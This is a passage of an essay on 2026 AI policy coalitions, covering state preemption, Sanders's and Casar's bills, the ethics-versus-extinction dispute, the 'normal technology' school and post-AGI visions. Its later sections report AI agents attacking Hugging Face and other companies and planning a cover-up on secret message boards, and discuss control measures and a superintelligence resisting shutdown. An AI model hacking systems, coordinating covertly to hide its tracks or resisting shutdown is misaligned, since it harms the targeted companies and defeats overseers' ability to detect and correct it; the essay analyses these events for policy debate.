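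Social conservatives can partly avoid the problem by relying on the states. The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and family life, has campaigned against preemption, a federal rule that overrides or bars state AI laws. In *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, the institute told Trump that its own poll with YouGov found Americans opposed preemption by 3 to 1. But in March, Institute for Family Studies (2026) reported that the White House had opposed bills in Florida and Utah, DeSantis's and Cox's own states, that would have required safeguards for minors and made AI companies publish child-safety plans.

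State legislators have doubts too. The consumer-protection half of DeSantis's plan failed in both a regular and a special session (Turner, *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*, 2026). Even the data-centre law passed only after the Florida House rewrote it following talks with the White House (Kiowa County Press, *Florida has new law regulating AI data centers*, 2026).

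Local control also protects less than its supporters might hope. A town that rejects a data centre may save its water and keep its electricity bills down, but a model running in another state can still replace the town's bookkeepers and become a companion to its children. Other towns will accept data centres for the tax revenue. Only national rules could cover all these cases, and Bannon accepts this when he asks for a national regulator.

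Hawley argues that elected politicians should write the rules, because "a country governed by experts is not a republic". This favours simple laws, such as an age limit or a right to sue, over an agency with wide discretion. In an Institute for Family Studies poll cited by Point of View, 90% of Americans supported letting families sue AI companies. A right to sue is close to the product liability David Sacks prefers and has the same weakness, since a family can usually sue only after a child has been harmed.

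## Fair distribution of power and wealth

Many on the left share Steve Bannon's fear of "technofeudalism" and have more ambitious plans for preventing it. Left populists, unions and AI ethics researchers want everyone to share the gains from AI, and they want the people it affects to have a say in how it is used. They also want to stop any company or ruler from using it to dominate everyone else. They most fear rule by a small, very rich group. They would leave more decisions to elected bodies, workers and local communities, and would accept slower development and lower profits.

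An oligarchy could arise without superintelligence. If ordinary AI could do most office work, strikes would lose much of their force, and more of the country's income would go to the owners of the AI, who could spend it on elections. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) compares this to states that live on oil money and so have little reason to look after their citizens. Norway avoided this problem, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. This fits the paper's advice that governments should legislate while they still depend on people's work.

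Some powerful people in technology have described the danger themselves. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, quotes Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison predicting that citizens will be "on their best behavior" because AI will record everything they do. International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026) quotes Sam Altman warning that it could be "extremely dystopian" for one person or company to use very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone.

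### Ethics researchers, unions and left populists

AI ethics researchers focus on harm that AI already does. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Gebru's institute, DAIR, works with communities that such technology harms, while the AI Now Institute focuses on the power of the companies behind it.

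According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers generally trace these harms to existing prejudice and inequality, which the technology amplifies. These researchers think uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. They tend to give extra weight to people who are already badly off, whereas safety researchers tend to look for the greatest benefit to the greatest number, including future generations. The two groups might therefore fund different work even if they agreed on the odds of a catastrophe.

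Doubts about AI's abilities have become harder to defend. The Hugging Face attack, for example, is hard to reconcile with some critics' dismissal of language models as "spicy autocorrect". But much of the ethics researchers' case doesn't depend on those doubts, since a more capable system can monitor and sort people more effectively.

Unions want bargaining power, consent and pay for their members, but those members' interests differ. Gage notes that the actors' and writers' unions are fighting over the use of their members' work to train AI, while the building trades want to construct data centres. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, hasn't brought them to a common position.

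Left populists want to change who owns AI. They would use public anger about jobs and electricity bills to win larger changes in who holds wealth and power. Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming* warns that other politicians will copy their language, promising to protect jobs while voting for the interests of the companies that eliminate them. That makes these politicians' bills a better guide to their aims than their speeches.

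### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders announced his moratorium in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI. Construction could resume only after Congress expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws to ensure that:

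- federal officials approve AI products before their release;
- policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- affected communities can refuse them;
- the data centres create union jobs with prevailing wages and apprenticeships.

The second condition would be impossible to meet if officials took it literally, because no policy could prevent every job loss. But Congress could decide what was enough to meet it, or repeal the moratorium. Gage describes the campaign as a way to slow construction until politicians have to negotiate over a broader policy, but some left populists think AI regulation shouldn't be tied to the fight over data centres.

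Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that construction would move abroad and take jobs, tax revenue and influence with it (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). Sanders's bill addresses this by banning exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. The ban would hold back countries that rely on American chips, but it would also push them towards Chinese ones.

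A long moratorium could even enrich the companies it targets. Existing data centres would keep running, and their owners could charge higher prices if demand for AI grew while construction was halted. The moratorium therefore makes more sense as a short-term way to pressure Congress than as a lasting policy.

Even a brief halt would take work away from the building trades. Gage cites a count of 75 data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, that stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026. The bill's promise of union jobs is little help to an electrician who needs work before Congress acts. Supporters can reply that most of the construction jobs end when the data centre is finished, and that the same electrician could wire houses instead, though someone would have to pay for the houses.

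### A tax on AI use

Representative Greg Casar proposes a "token tax" on AI companies, which charge many customers by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill he introduced in August 2026, lists starting rates of 2% of the market value of the tokens a company processes and 3% of its AI sales. The company would pay whichever amount was larger, so it couldn't avoid the tax by redefining a token. Both rates would rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, went above 5%.

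The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, named after Franklin Roosevelt's jobs programme of the 1930s. States, cities, unions and charities could apply for grants to hire people in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, lists support from the AFT and AFSCME, unions of teachers and public employees whose members already do some of this work. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar called a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute. That puts him closer to Josh Hawley than to Sanders, who would send people money.

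The tax would start small. If taxable sales were $200 billion a year, 3% would raise $6 billion, enough for 60,000 jobs that cost $100,000 each with benefits and administration. But if American unemployment rose by one percentage point, about 1.7 million more people would need work. Hiring them all would cost $170 billion, or 85% of those sales. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of workers. If AI does replace them, the programme will need either much higher rates or a much bigger AI industry.

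Many economists object to taxing something that businesses use to produce other things. The tax might lead a hospital to stop using AI to check scans, even if the checks were worth more than they cost to provide. A tax on profits interferes less with such choices. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation prefers to tax profits, while analysts at the Brookings Institution and the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy want broader reform of how the government taxes income from capital. Casar replies that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas AI use should grow as jobs disappear. Companies also pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, and his tax would partly offset that advantage for software. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites forecasts that the government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in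 2026 but only $404 billion in corporate taxes.

Economists have also proposed a less distorting version. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would tax AI services that people consume but not AI that businesses use to produce things. Irwin and colleagues build a token tax on this principle. Cloud companies would check how many tokens a developer had sold, and each government would tax the tokens its own residents used, so poorer countries without AI companies would also get revenue. But the exemption for business use would cover an insurer that replaced its clerks with AI, so this version might raise money efficiently while doing little to save jobs, which is half of what Casar wants.

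ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that automation has never caused a lasting fall in the demand for labour. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when real wages stagnated although output per worker grew quickly. Both can be right, because wages can stagnate for most of a person's working life without a permanent fall in the demand for labour, as they would have for a weaver who was 25 at the start of that period and about 65 at the end.

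### Public ownership

Sanders would go further and give the public half of the industry. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill he introduced in June 2026, would make companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI or advanced robotics pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. Companies with other large businesses would first have to separate those businesses from their AI work.

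A commission of seven people would vote the public's shares and place representatives on each company's board. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The board representatives could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit from other shareholders.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the cash would be hard to raise. Under the bill, these payments can't require the government to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Because private shareholders would own half of the companies and receive the same dividends, the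 companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year for the public to get $350 billion. Fast-growing technology companies usually pay small dividends or none.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the tax would dilute existing shareholders, encourage companies to seek political favours, and give competitors a common owner with little reason to make them compete. The revenue threshold is another problem, because the owners of a company whose revenue grew from $199 million to $201 million would lose half their stake. Congress could fix this by phasing the tax in.

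The political objection is harder to answer. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. Those dividends depend on who controls the shares. The Trump administration has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, and a president who can influence their boards gains power, whether or not voters gain any. Sanders's commission would provide some protection, but the same party could control the presidency and both of the congressional offices that draw up the lists.

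Sanders justifies public ownership by arguing that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity. That is a good reason for AI's makers to share the wealth, but it doesn't justify paying only Americans, as the fund would. A Kenyan novelist whose books helped to train a model has as strong a claim as an American one.

### Workers' consent

Consent rules require an employer to get agreement from workers or their representatives before using AI in certain ways. Under the 2023 Hollywood actors' contract, a studio that wants a digital replica of a performer must describe the intended use and get the performer's consent. If the studio uses the replica in place of the performer, it generally pays the performer for the days they would have worked. That year's writers' contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. In Germany, elected works councils have had a legal right since 1972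 to share decisions about technology that monitors employees. The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to set minimum national protections, centred on workers' rights, and let states go further.

The economic objection to a veto is that it protects people who already have jobs at the expense of customers and job seekers. But workers often use it to negotiate compensation. In 1960, dockworkers on America's West Coast accepted new machinery in return for about $5 million a year from employers towards pensions and guaranteed pay. Shipping became cheaper, though the deal did nothing for people who would otherwise have become dockworkers.

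Individual consent can also mean little. An unknown actor may agree to be scanned because she would lose her first role if she refused, so unions prefer rules that cover everyone. But a union can bargain only while the employer needs its members' work. If AI could do their whole job, a share in the company would protect them better than a contract.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

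Many ethics researchers say that warnings about extinction help AI companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. Gebru has questioned why people who invest heavily in AI also warn that it could destroy humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument with two premises: that talk of extinction has the four effects in the table, and that these effects distract people from present harms.

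| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and investment could also fund work on present harms |
| It lets executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives have long had such influence in other industries, where they usually play down risks |
| It helps companies turn discussion towards the future | Companies still respond to faults that hurt their brands, as Google did when it took an inaccurate image generator offline |
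| It leads politicians to write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk doesn't have to reduce attention to another, and rules for today's systems may make later ones safer. They concede that some trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

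Their examples show that politicians can still act on present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. Their evidence about attention comes mainly from a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that ethics organisations were still receiving funding. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and so has a stake in the paper's conclusion.

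In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich provided stronger evidence from three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. So the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms looks weak as a claim about public opinion.

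It is more plausible as a claim about money and officials' time. A foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both alignment and a study of biased hiring software. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers see the safety movement as better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs, though some safety researchers dispute that it has more resources. The experiments didn't measure any of this.

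Extinction warnings can also help the left. Sanders's moratorium bill cites them to support conditions that would protect jobs, civil rights and electricity customers.

### The TESCREAL dispute

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also criticise the beliefs behind the warnings. They coined the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about the singularity, modern cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space, and rationalists are a community that formed largely around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and is devoted to better reasoning.

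Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inspired the pursuit of AGI and inherited ideas from eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They think people who hope for a vast and superior future civilisation can too easily excuse harm to the poor and marginalised today. They prefer AI systems with defined tasks, which engineers can test properly. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) links this criticism to oligarchy, describing an "AI cult" of billionaires who want to make human labour unnecessary and replace democracy with their own rule.

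Critics of the label reply that it lumps together different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. Both points seem right. The label covers people who want superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want to forbid it, so it is a poor way to predict what someone will do. The history is partly accurate, since several people who shaped the field came from the Extropians' email list, but a warning's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Some evangelical leaders, who share almost none of these movements' hopes, also fear losing control of AI.

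The charge is more useful as a reason to ask AI developers what they want. Someone content for machines to replace humanity may accept risks that most people would refuse, so the public has a strong interest in knowing developers' aims before trusting them with a dangerous technology.

### Fairly shared but not reliably controlled

Suppose Sanders's fund owns half of every big AI company, one of them builds a superintelligence, and each American receives $20,000 a year from the proceeds. Then the engineers report that they can't reliably correct the system. Sharing the wealth fairly wouldn't make the system safer. It might make voters slower to act, because a family of four would lose $80,000 a year if the commission shut the system down.

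CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* quotes Sanders saying that public voting shares would let Americans "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives". The commission could use those votes to oppose a dangerous project at one company. But the bill forbids it from using them to coordinate competing companies, which might stop it from making them all pause together. Congress could add an exception for safety, but that wouldn't help if a superintelligence resisted being switched off.

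Gebru would probably reject the project from the start, because nobody could define everything such a system might do or test it properly. Unions could call for a shutdown, but a strike would have little effect if the system could run without their members. Less than three months after introducing the wealth fund, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with no exception for publicly owned systems. The ban is consistent with wanting people to have a say over AI, because they would have very little say over a system that nobody can control, even if they owned half of it and received an income from it.

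## Gradual change under existing institutions

The normal-technology school expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, while courts, regulators, employers and professions adapt to it and people stay in charge. Its members think this requires existing institutions to work better but doesn't require a special regime for AI, and they don't plan for a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. They most fear that a government will concentrate AI in a few licensed companies or agencies to avert a danger that never comes. They would leave decisions to the many bodies that already make them, from hospitals to legislatures, and accept that some harm will happen before anyone can prevent it.

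Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this vision in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They regard superintelligence, as usually described, as an incoherent idea. Mounk objected in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but agree that it will transform most work. They disagree with other groups about how fast this will happen and whether people will lose control.

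Policy pragmatists, who draft and negotiate ordinary legislation, also prefer to work through existing institutions. They don't have to expect gradual change to hold this view. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030, for example, may still think an audit requirement is the most Congress will pass.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Then people adopt the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and most economic effects come at the end.

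A model that passes the bar exam, for example, is evidence of progress in invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan pointed out that lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. A law firm needs a product that doesn't make up cases, lawyers have to learn when to trust it, and some uses may require new court rules. A better model would help with made-up cases but do little to speed up the courts.

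Reliability is a particular obstacle. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure it separately from accuracy. If its errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. That rate may be good enough for writing a draft that someone will check, but not for running a payroll.

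In his talk, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity would rise by less than 1%. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, added in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of how slowly people took up earlier systems than of how people work now.

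Slow adoption doesn't prove that AI will remain like earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this inference a non sequitur, because something new in kind could also arrive gradually at first. The limits on adoption speed are weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish it. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in a hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI, doesn't slow down a laboratory that uses AI to build more AI.

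### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor answer by distinguishing a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it can change in the world. A brilliant trading program can't move a bank's money without access to the accounts. They argue that a system can't overcome limits set by access, laws and physical materials by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside it. They therefore doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

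They also think few tasks resemble chess, where computing power lets a machine far outperform any person. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test, because AI could win every debate without getting anyone to act against their own interests.

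The two scholars argue that people can control AI in many ways besides giving it the right goals. Engineers can give an agent only the access it needs, monitor what it does, require a person's approval for serious actions and build in an automatic shutdown. None of these measures depends on the agent having the right goals. In 2025 the scholars wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

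The distinction between capability and power is weakest for hacking, because an agent that can break into computers can get access nobody gave it. Controls also work only if companies use them, and competition gives companies reasons to skip them.

### Resilience instead of prohibition

People can accept the economic argument without accepting the safety argument, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He agreed that its effects on jobs had been slow, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action.

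Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it

- restricts activity because of harm that people anticipate but haven't seen;
- burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of government.

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models a month later had all three features. The Sanders and Casar bill has the first and arguably the second, but it would go through Congress.

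Supporters of gradual change prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In cybersecurity, this means helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems, and paying researchers who report flaws. Against biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

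The history of computing offers some support for this view. A worm released by a graduate student in 1988 infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Azhar (2026) recalls in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* that the community responded by setting up a computer emergency response team. Later, tools that find software flaws far faster than any person became freely available, and defenders made good use of them. When the US government tried to restrict encryption, by contrast, it was holding back a technology that online banking later depended on.

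The two scholars argue that prohibition depends on a single chokepoint. Enriched uranium provides one for nuclear weapons, but they see no equivalent for AI, because the methods are well known and downloadable models are only months behind the best. This is only partly right, because advanced chips are a chokepoint for training the largest models, as MIRI assumes in its draft treaty. Chips are much less of a chokepoint for running a model that is already public.

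A more serious limitation is that resilience helps little against a disaster that allows no second chance, which is what Yampolskiy fears from superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments should identify specific routes to catastrophe and block each one. That is sensible for engineered viruses, but it protects less against a danger nobody has thought of.

They also concede that American governments have neglected resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund them. Critics of prohibition should therefore compare the restrictions Congress might actually pass with the resilience programme it might fund, which could be poor. The two approaches can also work together. The May essay accepts that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

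### What would show either side wrong

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides agreed that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people. The *AI 2027* side's median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, but they accept that strong AGI within the decade would mean their view had failed.

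An earlier sign could be a personal assistant that works without special setup. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Narayanan as saying that a fairly general assistant of this kind in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. Today's agents come close enough that whether they qualify depends on how reliable they must be. The joint statement set a demanding standard by comparing them with a human travel agent, who doesn't book a flight to London for a customer who asked for Paris.

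The *AI 2027* view would be hard to defend if AI took over AI research and progress still didn't accelerate much, for example because developers ran short of real-world data. But the two sides made similar predictions for the years before 2029, so most news from those years can't show which is right.

### The evidence of 2026

The table compares several of their claims with events since. The second and third claims come from the joint statement, so the *AI 2027* authors made them too.

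| Claim | Evidence from 2026 | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects take decades, even if capabilities advance quickly | In May, unemployment was below 5% and growth was average | Consistent, but the *AI 2027* authors also expected little change so soon |
| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | Against both sides, if mathematics counts as science |
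| AI won't work alone for long periods before strong AGI | Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | Largely against both sides |
| Risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it | Agents attacked other companies during tests | Against the normal-technology school |
| Recursive self-improvement is nowhere close | AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Weakens the claim without refuting it |

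Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems at once, with an average of about three hours of computing time allotted to each. The theory of speed limits can account for this quite well. A proof needs no customers, clinical trials or licence, and a computer can check it, so one would expect mathematics to have the fewest obstacles. But the two scholars didn't make an exception for mathematics in advance, and their forecast about discovery was wrong on any ordinary reading.

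Software is a harder case because it is an industry. Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk at a machine-learning conference, that his own field was the first that needed to adapt. He and Kapoor argued in a June essay that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. Engineers can keep their jobs while the work changes completely, which is what the school predicts for most professions. But it predicted that this would take decades, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

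Elsewhere, change has been slower. The historian Lee Vinsel told colleagues in November that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). Thompson noted that employment and wages had risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. This is real evidence against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but we can infer little from it about employment in 2035.

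This summer's attacks by AI agents did the most damage to the school's safety argument. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that about 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face, and that they planned the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards. Anthropic's agents had hacked four companies and Meta's had hacked one. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that people needn't worry so much about the speed of development because risks appear at deployment, but these agents did harm before anyone had released them.

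Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to loss-of-control risks, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They still think known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but now say that controlling more capable agents will take new research, a considerable retreat from their earlier view that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

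People who expect gradual change think the rogue agent incidents confirm one of their main claims. The agents attracted enormous attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, so society had time to react. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was gloomier, concluding that later swarms might hide better and the next warning might come too late. Anthropic's and Meta's experience supports Cotra, because early failures give society time to react only if somebody finds them. According to a former OpenAI safety worker, writing in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, neither company had noticed its own incidents until OpenAI's became public.

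The school's position on recursive self-improvement has also shifted. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, but said their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. In August he and Kapoor reported from two case studies that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. These results give reason to doubt that the break has come, but they are weak evidence about how long it will take.

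The theory in "AI as Normal Technology" is hard to test with news about AI models, because Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They are right that impressive test results don't show economic effects. But if only those effects count as evidence, clear evidence against the theory may arrive too late to prepare. They have proposed turning their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system, which would help if they said beforehand which results would make them support stronger measures.

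### Whether this is a coalition

The normal-technology school barely qualifies as a coalition. Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers and lead a research team, but they have no organised membership. A review in the legal journal Jotwell describes their phrase as a potential catchphrase for "disaffected legal scholars and policy wonks". It also notes that their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes and job losses, which leaves room for allies among AI ethics researchers. Some of those potential allies dislike the word "normal". Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a talk in November called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Someone who wants schools to reject AI has good reason to resist the word, because it suggests that the only question left is how to use AI.

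The pragmatists are an even looser group. Gage lists them as a faction but finds that they put no super PAC money into the 2026 elections and "shape bill text, not campaigns". Shaping bill text can bring real influence. For example, whoever defines recursive self-improvement for Casar's "skinny bill" will help determine which companies have to change what they do. But people who draft bills usually depend on politicians with other motives to introduce those bills.

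The joint statement set out an agenda that people with opposite forecasts could support, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety research, even though both sides supported all three. A deadlocked Congress is unlikely to pass the drastic laws this school opposes, but it is also unlikely to fund the defences meant to make those laws unnecessary.

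## The far future and successors to humanity

Most campaigns over AI concern people alive today and their children. Longtermists also care about everyone who might live over the next million or billion years, possibly including digital minds. They most fear an irreversible mistake, such as a permanent dictatorship, and many would accept slower progress to leave the largest decisions to later generations. Successionists would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity if the AI were worthy of it. They most fear that people will hold greater minds back, and they would eventually let those minds make the decisions.

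### Five visions of life after AGI

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts hopeful visions into five clusters and presents them as ingredients that people can combine.

| Cluster | How it would work | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance makes cooperation pay | Everyone has so much that fighting for more isn't worth the risk, and AI agents make bargains cheap | Nobody gains decisive power first, people care more about what they have than about rank, and defence is cheaper than attack |
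| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone can leave | Weak parties can really leave, and everyone accepts the basic rules |
| Waypoint futures | People keep their options open while they work out what to aim for | Learning more is worth the delay, and the institutions that protect options don't become permanent themselves |
| Cosmic bargains | Humans accept a limited share of the universe and AI systems take the rest | The AI systems have a reason to keep the deal, and the share is big enough to live well in |
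| Extrapolated preferences | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, then acts on it | AI can do this without distortion, and people's considered wishes agree or they can bargain over the rest |

The abundance argument depends on extra wealth mattering less to people who already have a lot. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. A country with five times a subsistence income is considering conquering an equally rich neighbour. Victory would double its income, and defeat would leave it at subsistence. The attack is worthwhile if its chance of victory is above 70%. If both countries were 100 times richer, the chance would have to be above 90%. Abundance therefore discourages war, but a confident attacker might still start one. A ruler who valued every extra dollar equally would need only about even odds, however rich both countries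 were.

Liberal pluralism needs an enforcer to stop powerful communities from trapping their members, and nobody can be free to leave that enforcer's authority. Digital minds add an odder problem, because their makers could design them never to want to leave their community, however badly their lives were going.

Cosmic bargains have a similar weakness, because people would have to know that a superintelligence meant to keep its promise. If they understood its mind well enough to know that, they could probably have built one that shared their values.

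The best-known proposal for extrapolating preferences is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI system would act only where people's considered wishes strongly agreed, would need less agreement to prevent something they would regret, and would stop if it found no agreement. In a decentralised version, each person has an AI agent that works out their wishes and bargains with the other agents. This version gives less authority to any single system, but it has no way to catch errors that nearly everyone shares; in a society of slave owners, for example, the agents might only have given their users better arguments for slavery.

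### Naming a destination or a process

Cosmic bargains fix who gets what in advance, while pluralist and waypoint visions rely on a process, or "generator", that should produce good outcomes without specifying them beforehand. Relying on a process is safer if people don't yet know what to aim for, but protecting it may require a permanent rule that no other rule can be made permanent. The map suggests entrenching this rule as constitutions do, so that changing it is hard but possible.

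Much of the disagreement over these visions comes from different beliefs about danger. Someone who fears that small groups will misuse AI may accept more concentrated power, while someone who fears a permanent dictatorship will want power spread out. The author favours liberal pluralism and acknowledges drawing almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism and related philosophy. Religious visions are largely missing, although churches have thought about good futures for much longer than these fields have.

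The author's main complaint is that most visions describe a stable world after AGI but don't explain the transition to it, the years when AI is improving quickly, institutions aren't ready and it isn't settled who will hold power. For example, abundance might eventually make war pointless, but governments that expect a permanent settlement have a reason to seize what they can beforehand. A workshop organiser was just as critical, writing in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

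The *AI 2027* team has since tried to fill the gap with a new scenario. *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) introduces it as a best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence. One of the first readers to reply doubted that politicians would care. That doubt is serious because a theory of transition needs someone willing to carry it out.

### MacAskill on survival and flourishing

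In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still miss most of what the future could be worth. He multiplies the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe this century by the value of the future if it does, as a percentage of the best feasible future's value. In an example close to his own views, the chance is 80% and the value is 10%. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much.

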